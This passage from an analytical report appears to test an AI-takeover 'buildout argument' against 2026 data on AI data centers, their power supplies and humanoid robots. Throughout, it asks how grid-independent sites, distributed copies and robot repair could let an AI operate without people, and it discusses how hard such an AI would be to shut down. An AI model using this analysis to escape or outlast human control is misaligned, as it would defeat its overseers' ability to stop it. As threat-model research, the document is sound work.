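These motives are enough to explain the spending without any influence from a scheming AI. Alphabet's finance team does use AI agents to help reconcile charges and pay invoices, according to S&P Global, but those tasks are much more limited than deciding to build a data center.

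AI systems do affect the budgets in one ordinary way, by being useful enough to sell. Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. When a model does its job well, customers pay to use it more and the company hosting it buys more chips, whatever the model's goals are.

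## Which data centers are being built, and what powers them?

Many of the chips these companies buy go into sites so large that their construction can be tracked in satellite images. The best-known sites belong to Stargate, the data center building program of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI.

### Stargate

OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate in Washington on January 21, 2025. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in computing infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. The other initial investors were Oracle, which runs cloud data centers, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. The partners promised jobs, economic growth and "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". They therefore claimed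 both the commercial and military motives that step 2 of the buildout argument assumes.

OpenAI wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had committed to securing 10 GW of computing capacity in the United States by 2029 and had already passed that mark. "Securing" here means signing contracts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported that OpenAI had signed for 10 GW and that Stargate had become a catchall brand for all its data center plans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, OpenAI had signed for three of the ten gigawatts in the previous 90 days, including two from Amazon, which had no part in the original Stargate venture.

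Far less is running. Crews began clearing land for the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024, eight months before the announcement. The developer Crusoe put up eight buildings, Oracle owns the chips in them, and OpenAI uses those chips. The research group Epoch AI tracks such sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first building was fully working in September 2025, 16 months after land clearing began. A year later, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI thinks the last two followed by November 1, 2026, which would bring the site to 824 MW, but it inferred that date from the pace of the earlier buildings.

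These figures are for IT power, the amount the computers can draw. Cooling and other equipment need more, which brings Abilene's total to about 1.2 GW. Announcements often don't specify whether they mean IT power or total power. Even careful observers can misjudge how much is running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) at first listed 0.6 GW as operating at Abilene in April, when four buildings looked finished from above. Oracle then said only 200 MW of IT power was operational, and Epoch AI cut its figure to 0.3 GW within a week.

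That April survey covered seven American sites: Abilene, two others in Texas, and one each in New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio. None of the six besides Abilene had any capacity running, and most were projected to be finished in late 2028. Once finished, the seven would draw over 9 GW, somewhat less than New York City's summer peak, with Abilene accounting for about an eighth of that. The other two Texas sites expected their first finished buildings late in 2026, so slightly more capacity may now be running, though chips must be installed in a finished building before it adds any.

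OpenAI has since signed up for larger sites. 李 reported in *云支出目标狂飙至7500亿美元* that OpenAI agreed in July 2026 to take 3.2 GW from the utility Georgia Power for a site that will start up in 2028 and be finished in 2032. A plan for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, on land where the US government used to enrich uranium, followed in August. SB Energy (2026), the SoftBank subsidiary that will build and own the campus, said OpenAI would use 8 GW of IT power there, nearly ten times what Abilene has. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, is providing credit support for the first 4.25 GW. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028.

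The Decoder reported that OpenAI had paused a project in Britain because of high energy costs, dropped one in Norway and decided against expanding Abilene. The expansion would have taken Abilene to 2.1 GW. Microsoft then arranged with Crusoe to use the 900 MW site next door. OpenAI's decision therefore did not stop the construction, and the buildout argument does not depend on which company becomes the tenant.

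The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the largest foreign site, a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi led by G42, an Emirati AI company. Its first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces then named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that the rest of the campus would probably be split among several locations. Officials were considering air defenses, underground halls, and more backup power and cooling. G42 said the work was progressing as planned.

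Karnofsky expected AIs to need a "headquarters" that people could not easily attack. The Emirati plans would give a data center some of that protection for reasons unrelated to AI takeover, though people would still command the air defenses. The attacks are also evidence for Lee's side, because they put data centers out of action for months without anyone having to disconnect the power.

### Other large sites

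The table compares Abilene with five other sites, using estimates from Epoch AI for late 2026. All figures are for IT power.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Planned GW | Running GW | Main source of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, which took over xAI | 1.53 | 1.25 | Its own gas turbines, with batteries |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1.93 | 1.04 | The grid |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 0.82 | 0.82 | Gas turbines on site and the grid |
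| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2.26 | 0.37 | The grid |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 2.06 | 0 | The grid, with new gas plants nearby |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | Probably G42 | 1.00 | 0 | Gas, nuclear and solar |

Together the six would have 9.6 GW, of which about 3.5 GW was running. The zero for Abu Dhabi may already be out of date, since Epoch AI, in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, expected the first 200 MW in December 2026 and the full gigawatt around January 2028.

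These numbers are approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says about 80 percent of its estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site listed at 1 GW probably has between 0.7 and 1.4 GW. It leaves out projects where construction hasn't started. Some sources appear to disagree because they count different things. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) gave the Indiana site up to 2.2 GW of electricity, while Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives it 1.93 GW for the computers alone. The difference is about what one would expect cooling to use.

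Lee thought that permits and curious officials would slow anyone trying to build a robot factory. For data centers, the time from clearing land to a first working building has varied widely. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts Microsoft's time at 33 months, ending in April 2026. Colossus 2, which started beside an existing building, took less than eight months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more with each watt.

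So far the buildout is mostly American. The Chinese company Huawei has a site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that runs on its own Ascend chips, with 170 MW running and 351 MW planned, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. In early November Epoch AI put the site's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

The largest sites hold only part of the world's AI computing capacity. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covered at the end of November had 15.7 GW of IT power, 28 percent of it at the five largest. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it then covered held 44 percent of the world total, which leaves more than half in smaller or undiscovered facilities. An AI with copies running across large and small sites alike would keep some of them if people shut down only the best-known sites.

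### How many chips a gigawatt can run

The conversion from power to chips is a single division:

number of chips = power available for computers ÷ power used per chip

Each building at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power, and Crusoe said that it holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That comes to 2.06 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including the chip's share of the surrounding server and network equipment. Suppose that a site has 1 GW of IT power, that it uses only chips of this kind, and that it fills every rack and needs no power in reserve. Then

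1,000,000 kW ÷ 2.06 kW ≈ 485,000 chips

Two other sources give similar figures. The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce that a server with 72 slightly newer chips uses about 140 kW, which works out to about 514,000 chips per gigawatt. The first group of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 had 210 MW of server power, or about 524,000 chips per gigawatt, though the 210 MW leaves out some of the equipment around the servers.

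Epoch AI normally assumes that a whole facility, including cooling, draws 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power. An announced gigawatt that has to cover all of this would run about 350,000 to 400,000 chips, fewer than if it covered only the IT equipment.

By a rough calculation, the chips at the data center in Abilene, Texas, could run about 20 million copies of an AI able to do a remote worker's job. Epoch AI estimates that the chips can perform 2.02 × 10^21 simple (8-bit) operations per second at their peak, and Karnofsky's rough example assumed that each copy needs 10^14. Real workloads rarely reach peak speed, and such an AI might need more precise arithmetic or far more operations, so the true number could be much lower. One percent of the estimate would still be 200,000 copies, all able to work without rest.

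### Grid contracts and private power plants

A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Data center companies have been buying electricity from almost anyone who sells it in bulk, and their deals differ in a way that matters a great deal for an AI trying to operate without people.

Most data center power deals are contracts for electricity from the grid. Under a power purchase agreement, a power plant feeds electricity into the shared network and the data center draws electricity from it, perhaps hundreds of miles away. The contract settles who pays for the electricity. It may lead to a new plant being built or an old one staying open, but it doesn't give the data center a private supply. If the grid fails, the data center can run only what its backup generators can power.

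A plant beside the data center can power it without the grid only if it has the right equipment. It needs its own lines to the site, controls that keep voltage and frequency steady (a job many plants share on the grid), the ability to start from a complete stop without outside electricity, and spare generators for when some break down. Engineers call such a system an island. "Behind the meter" means only that the power does not pass through the utility's meter, and many such plants still rely on the grid to keep voltage and frequency steady.

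A data center is physically independent of the grid only if it runs as an island, generating its own power with no grid connection, and it still needs fuel. The table lists the main deals with a known capacity and date.

| Deal | Capacity | Date | How the power arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Three Mile Island restart, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Restart due 2027 | Grid |
| Google: Duane Arnold restart, Iowa | 615 MW | Restart due early 2029 | Grid |
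| Amazon: Susquehanna reactors, Pennsylvania | 1,920 MW | Reactors running; full supply by 2032 | Grid |
| Meta: Clinton reactor, Illinois | 1,121 MW | Reactor running; contract starts June 2027 | Grid |
| Google: small reactors from Kairos Power | 500 MW | 2030 to 2035; not yet built | Grid |
| Colossus 2: gas turbines | About 900 MW in June 2026 | Running | Private lines |
| Shackelford County, Texas: gas generators | About 2 GW | First building due late 2026 | Private network |
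| Doña Ana County, New Mexico: gas | About 2.2 GW | Late 2028 | Private networks |
| Meta's Hyperion: three gas plants | 2.3 GW | 2028 and 2029 | Grid |
| Pike County, Ohio: gas | 9.2 GW | Planned, mostly after 2028 | Grid |
| Microsoft's Fairwater: solar | 250 MW | Under contract | Grid |

### Nuclear contracts

In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of power from a unit at Three Mile Island that its owner, Constellation, had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Constellation first planned to restart the unit in 2028 and later moved the date up to 2027. The plant's other unit partly melted down in 1979. Google reached a similar deal with NextEra Energy in October 2025 for most of the output of the Duane Arnold nuclear plant, which had closed in 2020.

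Meta and Amazon contracted for power from reactors that were already running. Such a contract can keep a plant from closing, as Meta's may do for the Clinton plant, but it does not increase the current electricity supply. The four deals cover about 4.5 GW, of which only the 1.45 GW from restarts would come from returning closed plants to service.

Amazon's deal started out closer to a private supply. In March 2024 the power company Talen sold Amazon a data center campus next to its Susquehanna plant, which was to feed the campus directly. Other utilities objected that Amazon would be relying on the grid without paying its share. That November, federal regulators rejected a request to raise the direct supply from 300 to 480 MW. In June 2025 Amazon and Talen signed a contract running to 2042 for twice the 960 MW that the original deal had allowed for the campus, and agreed to send the power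 through the grid instead. This suggests that Amazon cared more about the amount of power than about independence from the grid.

Even with the direct connection, the campus would still have depended on the grid. US rules require reactors to have outside power for their safety equipment, and most American reactors shut down when the grid around them fails.

Small reactors might eventually suit an AI cut off from the world much better than gas turbines, if they can run for years on one load of fuel, as the developer Oklo intends. They have a fraction of a normal reactor's output, and their makers hope to produce them in factories. Google signed a deal with Kairos Power in October 2024. The same month, Amazon invested in X-energy, aiming for more than 5 GW by 2039. In January 2026 Meta agreed with TerraPower and Oklo on up to 4 GW by 2035, and also agreed to buy power from existing reactors.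 None of the new reactors was due to deliver power before 2030. These companies mostly plan to sell into the grid, and a small reactor would need the same equipment as any other plant to run without it.

### Gas turbines

Gas is the power source most likely to make a data center independent of the grid soon. Companies chose it for speed, because connecting to the grid can mean waiting years in a queue. At least three of the seven Stargate sites in Epoch AI's April survey were to use their own gas plants to avoid the wait, at a higher cost.

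xAI went furthest. Its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, started up in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived, and has since received grid power, about 300 MW of it according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. For Colossus 2, the company put its turbines at an old power plant site in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, and ran its own lines to the data center. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that it may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval. The turbines could support about 900 MW of IT power in June 2026. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* says that only Colossus 1 draws firm grid power at all. If that is right, the largest AI data center in the world already runs on private electricity.

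The Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, follows the same approach. Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate* describes a microgrid, or private power network, of hundreds of gas generators that would produce all the site's electricity. The pipeline company Energy Transfer will supply the gas, according to Cleanview. Cleanview expects most of the buildings and power to arrive in 2027, while Epoch AI expects the whole site to be finished in late 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* listed no computers running there in July 2026. Its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists the New Mexico site, which will have two gas microgrids, as still under construction.

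Having hundreds of small generators makes it easier to run a site disconnected from the grid, because a few can fail without cutting its power. As an invented example, suppose a site needs 400 generators and has 440. If 1 percent of the remaining generators break permanently each month and nobody repairs them, the site drops below 400 in the tenth month. Without maintenance, real engines would probably fail faster. Private generators protect a data center against a failing grid, but they also add several hundred machines that someone has to repair.

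Three new gas plants will serve Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, but the utility Entergy will own them and connect them to its grid. Lockwood's *AI datacenters* gives their total capacity as 2.3 GW and their cost as $3.2 billion. Three of Hyperion's buildings looked complete in September 2026, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects no computing there before the end of 2028, when Entergy expects to have the first two plants running. If so, the finished buildings will go unused for about two years for lack of electricity. Epoch AI expects the site to reach full size only in 2029, with the third plant.

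The largest campus yet announced is planned for Pike County. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes a March 2026 proposal for 9.2 GW of gas generation and about $4.2 billion of high-voltage lines. OpenAI says the first 800 MW will largely use the utility AEP's existing equipment, and that later phases will need new plants connected to the grid. The campus would therefore have nearly enough generation for its own needs but would share it with the rest of the grid. The published plans do not describe the switches and controls that would determine whether the campus could disconnect from the grid in an emergency.

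### Solar power and batteries

Solar and wind power reach these sites mostly through the grid. Vantage, the developer of the Stargate site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, due in late 2028, says that 70 percent of the site's power will come from solar, wind and batteries. Meta has pledged to match the gas power for Hyperion, its Louisiana site, with 1.5 GW of clean energy. Such a pledge can help pay for wind and solar farms elsewhere, but Hyperion will still run on whatever the grid supplies at any given moment.

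Lockwood reports in *Mount Pleasant* that Microsoft has tied its Fairwater site to an agreement for 250 MW of solar generation. Solar farms reach their rated output only in strong sun. If this one averages a quarter of its rated output, it would produce about 62 MW, a sixth of the IT power Fairwater had running in July 2026 and less than 3 percent of what Microsoft plans there.

At Colossus 2, batteries already operate between the turbines and the computers. They can absorb the sudden swings in demand that make AI sites hard to supply, which a site without a grid connection needs more than others do. In Michigan, the Stargate project is paying for a battery system to support DTE, the utility that will provide all the site's power. SB Energy plans to build generation and storage for most of the power at its site in Milam County, Texas, but as of April it had not specified what kind of generation.

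Solar panels and batteries could in principle run a data center without fuel deliveries, so they best suit the slow rebuilding that some writers imagine after a takeover. But supplying 1 GW around the clock would take at least 4 GW of panels, assuming the same average output as before, and 14 gigawatt-hours of storage to cover 14 hours of darkness, plus a margin for cloudy days. None of these projects comes close to those amounts.

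### What the sites add to an AI's physical base

In terms of the six-layer checklist, these projects supply many running computers and, in a few places, electricity that does not depend on the grid. Colossus 2 accounts for about 1.25 GW of the 3.5 GW running at the six sites compared above, and part of Abilene's supply also comes from its own turbines. The two large gas-powered Stargate sites in Texas and New Mexico would add more than 3 GW of IT power by the end of 2028. Every building also includes the cooling that its chips need to run.

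None of the plans for these sites includes machines that could do repairs and general physical work without people, such as replacing a broken server or overhauling a turbine. Private power plants add to this work, and they need a steady supply of gas through pipelines that other companies run.

The sites also lack chip fabrication. The closest to having it is the Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio. SoftBank and Foxconn, a large electronics manufacturer, run it mainly as a factory for AI servers and data center equipment, but the chips have to come from elsewhere. If 30 percent of chips wear out each year, as *GATE* assumes, a site with 1 GW of IT power needs about 145,000 new chips a year to stay full.

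In Abu Dhabi, that number is subject to a political limit. Reported export agreements suggest that G42 and Oracle could bring in about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. At the same rate of wear, the stock would level off at around 333,000 chips, which would use about 0.7 GW. Newer chips that each draw more power would raise the total power use, but the campus would still depend on chips made by others and on Washington's permission to export them.

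## How far have humanoid robots come?

To replace a server or overhaul a turbine, a machine has to be able to move around and use its hands. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use in factories at the end of 2024, including 542,000 installed that year. Most are arms bolted to the floor that repeat a programmed motion. Makers of humanoid robots want to sell more flexible machines.

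### How many robots makers have delivered

The Chinese company Unitree, now one of the two largest makers, sold five humanoids in 2023 and 410 in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. For 2025, the research firm Omdia estimated a worldwide total of about 13,000 (TechNode, 2026), while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gave a higher estimate.

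Humanoid robot shipments in 2026 beat some forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected China, which makes nearly all humanoids, to sell about 28,000 that year. Makers worldwide had shipped more than 38,000 by the end of September, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). In August, Counterpoint Research (2026) forecast more than 50,000 for the full year, about three times its 2025 count. But all the humanoids shipped since the start of 2025 equal little more than 1 percent of the number of industrial robots in use.

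Counts of humanoid robots for the first half of 2026 vary considerably. A report in TechNode (2026) gave 19,100, Counterpoint found 22,000, and Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, cited nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. A Chinese industry committee claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to Tao and Zhang (2026) in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*.

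Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a humanoid. UBTech, another large Chinese maker, sold 921 full-size humanoids in that half-year but 16,123 across all its humanoid product lines, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). Counterpoint counts only about a thousand for UBTech. Adding the other 15,000 would bring Counterpoint's total to about 37,000, close to the committee's. Counts may also differ in whether they include robots on wheels. Counterpoint ranks Galbot third, and Galbot's models include two arms on a wheeled base. Unitree counts only two-legged robots in its own total of about 18,000 built by August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

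| Maker | Delivered | Price per robot | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (China) | About 5,200 in 2025; 9,700 in the first half of 2026 | At most $31,000 on average | Revenue above 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) by 2027 |
| Unitree (China) | Over 5,500 in 2025; over 7,000 in the first half of 2026 | From about $13,500; average $25,000 in 2025 | – |
| UBTech (China) | About 1,000 in 2025; 921 full-size robots in the first half of 2026 | About $95,000 with custom work | 5,000 of its Walker S factory robots in 2026 |
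| Figure (US) | Over 350 in total by May 2026 | – | One robot an hour from its factory |
| Tesla (US) | None to outside customers | Target of $20,000 | A line for a million a year; outside deliveries from about the end of 2027 |

The average prices for AgiBot and UBTech are revenue divided by the number of robots. AgiBot's revenue may include other products, so its true average could be lower. UBTech's revenue includes solutions tailored to each customer, which helps explain why its robots cost so much more than Unitree's. Unitree's average price was about $85,000 in 2023, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, so it fell 70 percent in two years. The cheapest robots are small, though. Unitree's G1, which starts at $13,500, is the size of a child.

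Tesla has the largest plans but has shown the fewest results. It had hoped to make 5,000 of its Optimus robots in 2025, but the hands were holding up production, Drew reported in *Why Hands Are a Handful for Tesla's Humanoid Robots*. Tesla was left with a stockpile of bodies without hands and forearms, according to TechSpot's *Tesla temporarily halts mass production of Optimus robots citing design challenges*. In October 2026 the company announced early production on a line in Fremont, California, where it used to make cars. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said it would take at least another year to reach the planned rate of about 20,000 robots a week, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. Tesla is also building a second line in Texas, with a long-term goal of ten million robots a year. But it has not disclosed how many robots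 it has made or any orders or revenue from them, 易 (2026) noted in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*.

The robot maker Figure said its factory had gone from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, as reported by Smartotics (2026), a robotics news digest. Running day and night at that rate, the factory would make about 8,800 robots a year, roughly what AgiBot ships in six months. According to the digest, Figure's bottleneck might now be finding customers who could use so many.

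The American-Norwegian company 1X began taking orders for NEO, its $20,000 home robot, in October 2025, with the first deliveries planned for 2026.

### Who is paying

Investors have put billions of dollars into humanoid robot companies. Figure raised $675 million in February 2024 and more than $1 billion in September 2025, when investors valued it at $39 billion. Unitree sold shares on the Shanghai exchange in 2026, planning to raise about $904 million at a valuation of about $9 billion, according to Humanoid.guide's *Unitree humanoid IPO values robot maker at about $9B*. The Chinese government supports the industry heavily and included humanoids in its five-year plan for 2026–2030.

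Humanoids still attract far less money than data centers. AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech had combined revenue of about $660 million in the first half of 2026, including sales of four-legged robots and other products. In the same six months, the four hyperscalers spent roughly $305 billion on capex, more than 400 times as much. Tesla expects to spend about $20 billion on capex in 2026, but that also covers cars, batteries and much else.

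Unitree already makes a profit, earning 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026 as its revenue rose 56 percent to 1.8 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). UBTech lost 339 million yuan in the first half of the year. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* (2026) attributes losses among the Chinese makers to heavy research spending.

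Few humanoid robots go to factories. Counterpoint found that more than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19 percent went to service jobs such as greeting and guiding customers. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. Research and education brought in 73.6 percent of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to eWeek. At UBTech, by contrast, education accounted for less than 4 percent of revenue from full-size humanoids.

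The TechNode report put the "industrial and commercial" share of shipments above 70 percent. That share may include robots shipped to companies that rent them out to dance, since those companies are commercial customers. AgiBot's small X2 is popular with such companies in China. If TechNode did include them, the two counts could both be right, even though they seem to conflict.

Counterpoint earlier predicted that the world would have more than 100,000 humanoids by 2027, and that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72 percent of that year's installations. The first prediction looks likely to come true, since about 66,000 robots will have shipped in 2025 and 2026 if this year's forecast holds. For the second to come true, the share going to factories and warehouses would have to roughly quadruple in about a year.

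### What the robots do at work

The best-documented factory trial of humanoid robots is Figure's, which ran for eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure says its robots handled more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 1,250 hours and helped build over 30,000 cars. That is about three parts per car and one part every 50 seconds. The hours average about 26 a week, less than a full-time employee works. If several robots shared those hours, each worked even less.

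Chinese companies are trying robots in similar jobs. AgiBot has placed groups of its G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and at the car-parts maker Joyson. Galbot has tested robots at the battery company CATL and runs unstaffed pharmacies with the delivery company Meituan. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) describes the makers as putting robots on "trial factory lines", so much of this is still testing. Counterpoint expects moving materials, sorting and inspection to become practical first. At a Beijing trade fair in August, a robot called Tien Kung 3.0 showed how it would inspect a power facility. A data center without people would need that skill, but inspecting equipment is much easier than repairing it.

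Humanoid robots are slow. Early in 2026 a UBTech executive told the Financial Times that the company's factory model was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. Slowness may not matter much if robots can work longer hours than people. Suppose a robot works at 40 percent of human speed and spends a third of its time charging or under repair. It would still run 112 hours a week and do about 45 hours' worth of human work, slightly more than a full-time employee.

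Durability is therefore more important than speed, and less is known about it. Musk said in October that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus did not wear out after a month of use. If the robots lasted only a month and nobody could repair them, keeping 10,000 at work would use up 120,000 a year, more than twice the roughly 50,000 that all makers together are likely to ship in 2026.

It is also hard to tell how much of the work the robots do by themselves. In December 2025, an Optimus handing out water bottles in Miami raised both hands toward its head and fell over backward. Fortune (2025) reported that people were asking how autonomous it was, since the gesture looked like a remote operator taking off a headset. 1X tells customers openly that a person may take control of NEO for chores it can't do alone. On an earnings call, Musk dismissed impressive online robot videos as scripted or remotely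 operated and said that no humanoid could yet handle general work, according to AllMind's transcript. He had a reason to belittle the other robots, since he was about to promise that Optimus would be the first to do so, but his statement covered his own robots too.

### How the models that control them learn

A humanoid usually needs two kinds of control. The first keeps it upright and moves its legs. Engineers train this part mostly by trial and error in simulation, where a virtual robot falls millions of times and a program rewards it for staying on its feet. This works well enough that cheap robots can already run and do martial arts.

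The other kind decides what the hands should do, and it is much less mature. Many companies use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the phones in the tray" and produces movements. To train one, people operate robots remotely while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. The model learns to imitate the recordings. It can then practice on its own and receive a reward when it succeeds. Some newer systems also predict what will happen next, which should help with long tasks where an early mistake ruins a later step.

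Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots trained on such recordings can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Early in 2026, Unitree used its own model to assemble joint motors in its factory. But as of its share-sale filing that March, it had not yet deployed its general-purpose model at scale in the robots it sells.

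Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable store of robot movement data exists. Companies have to make this data, which is why so many humanoids go to training centers. Tesla has no fleet of working robots to learn from, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 and have them practice in what it calls an Optimus Academy. That could be nearly as many robots as all makers shipped in the first half of 2026, and none would be working for customers.

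### Minds or bodies?

If Cotra is right that humanoids lack good minds more than good bodies, progress in AI could quickly make existing machines useful. Lee disagreed in their debate because he thought the bodies were also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Lee said dancing is easier for robots than it looks because it is "just physics".

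The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, makes a stronger claim about touch. According to Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, he argues that robots don't even have the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels. If so, a model can't learn from that information however many demonstrations it watches. Collier said Brooks's critics reply that robots might get by with different senses, as self-driving cars do by adding radar and laser scanners to cameras that see less well than a human eye. Brooks also warns that a walking robot that loses its balance can fall on someone.

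Lee's other complaint was durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A person, by contrast, can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. Musk made nearly the same point in October, when he said that Optimus's fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and that robots can't heal. One of Tesla's engineers added that the custom gears were not reliable enough yet. Tesla has an incentive to play down such problems, so these admissions are good evidence for Lee's complaint.

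Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, thinks hardware is not the bottleneck. Since the late 1940s, people have done skilled work through remotely operated machines, handling radioactive material and later building structures under the sea and performing surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Robot hands are already better than that. Binder adds that work done by machines doesn't have to be designed for human hands. For example, a robot arm can have a built-in drill instead of gripping one. Lee similarly conceded that if robots were cheap and reliable but had clumsy hands, people could give machines bigger knobs.

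These examples count more against Brooks's objection than Lee's. They show that a machine can do delicate work without a human sense of touch, but not that it can do so cheaply for years without a technician nearby. Binder says that remote control was worth the trouble only where a person could not be present. That is a serious limitation for a business, which can usually hire someone. An AI that had outlived everyone could not hire anyone, so Lee's doubts about cost bear more on whether companies will build a large robot workforce for profit than on whether an AI could use one.

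One way to test who is right is to have a skilled person operate a humanoid remotely. If the operator can do a repair that the robot's own model can't, the model is the limitation. If the operator fails too, the problem is the hand, the sensors or a poor remote link. Cotra proposed another test: whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If someone could, the remaining problem would be lowering the price. She would also like to see a chart of how robot hands are improving next to one of how many robots makers produce.

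Tesla's list of unsolved problems includes the AI, the hands and mechanical wear, so both sides may be right about the robots of 2026. They disagree more about which problem will persist. Better AI would help engineers design better hands, but they would still have to test a gear for months to find out how well it holds up.

### From a working machine to wide use

Even a robot that works can take years to spread. Lee's example of this lag is Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels that drive four miles an hour. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, is a more demanding case. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In early 2026 it had roughly 3,000 cars and gave more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, but most taxis in the United States still had drivers.

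Waymo was delayed first by its software. Lee recalled that it handled 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99 percent would take. This was a problem with the AI driving the car, as Cotra also believes. After the software worked, Waymo still had to get cars built and win approval city by city. Smarter AI might greatly shorten the time needed to develop the software, but it would shorten manufacturing and approval much less.

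Humanoids could spread faster than robotaxis in some places, such as fenced-off server halls, where a robot meets no pedestrians and its owner doesn't need a city's permission to use it. They could also spread more slowly, because general repair involves thousands of different tasks, while driving is only one. Makers shipped about five times as many humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 as Waymo had cars at the start of the year, but Waymo's cars earn fares without a driver, and most of the humanoids have no comparable job.

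Lee expects cheaper, specialized machines to do most physical work and people to do the remaining 1 to 5 percent. A simple arm can often do 90 percent of a task if someone sets a box of parts beside it. He called humanoids "a canary in the coal mine" because they are the robots most likely to take over the work left to people. Binder would answer that factories can change their layout so that no one has to bring the parts to the arm.

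### What the spending shows about step 2

Robot makers have the motives that step 2 of the buildout argument assumes. Unitree makes robots because it can sell them at a profit, and Tesla makes them because Musk expects a huge market. The Chinese government wants its companies to lead in robotics. An AI that wanted robots would therefore not have to persuade any of them to pursue the technology.

Customers have not yet shown that they want general physical labor from humanoid robots at a price makers can meet. Cloud companies have more orders than they can fill, while robot makers sell mainly to laboratories, entertainers and companies trying to teach robots to work. If the teaching fails, those buyers will not order enough robots for a factory that can make a million a year, and investors may stop funding new factories. Step 2 has already happened with computers but is still a forecast for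 robots.

Shipments have tripled in a year, the kind of rise Lee said would count against his view. He may reasonably want to see more, since shipments are still only 50,000 a year and he thinks replacing human workers would require 100 million to a billion.

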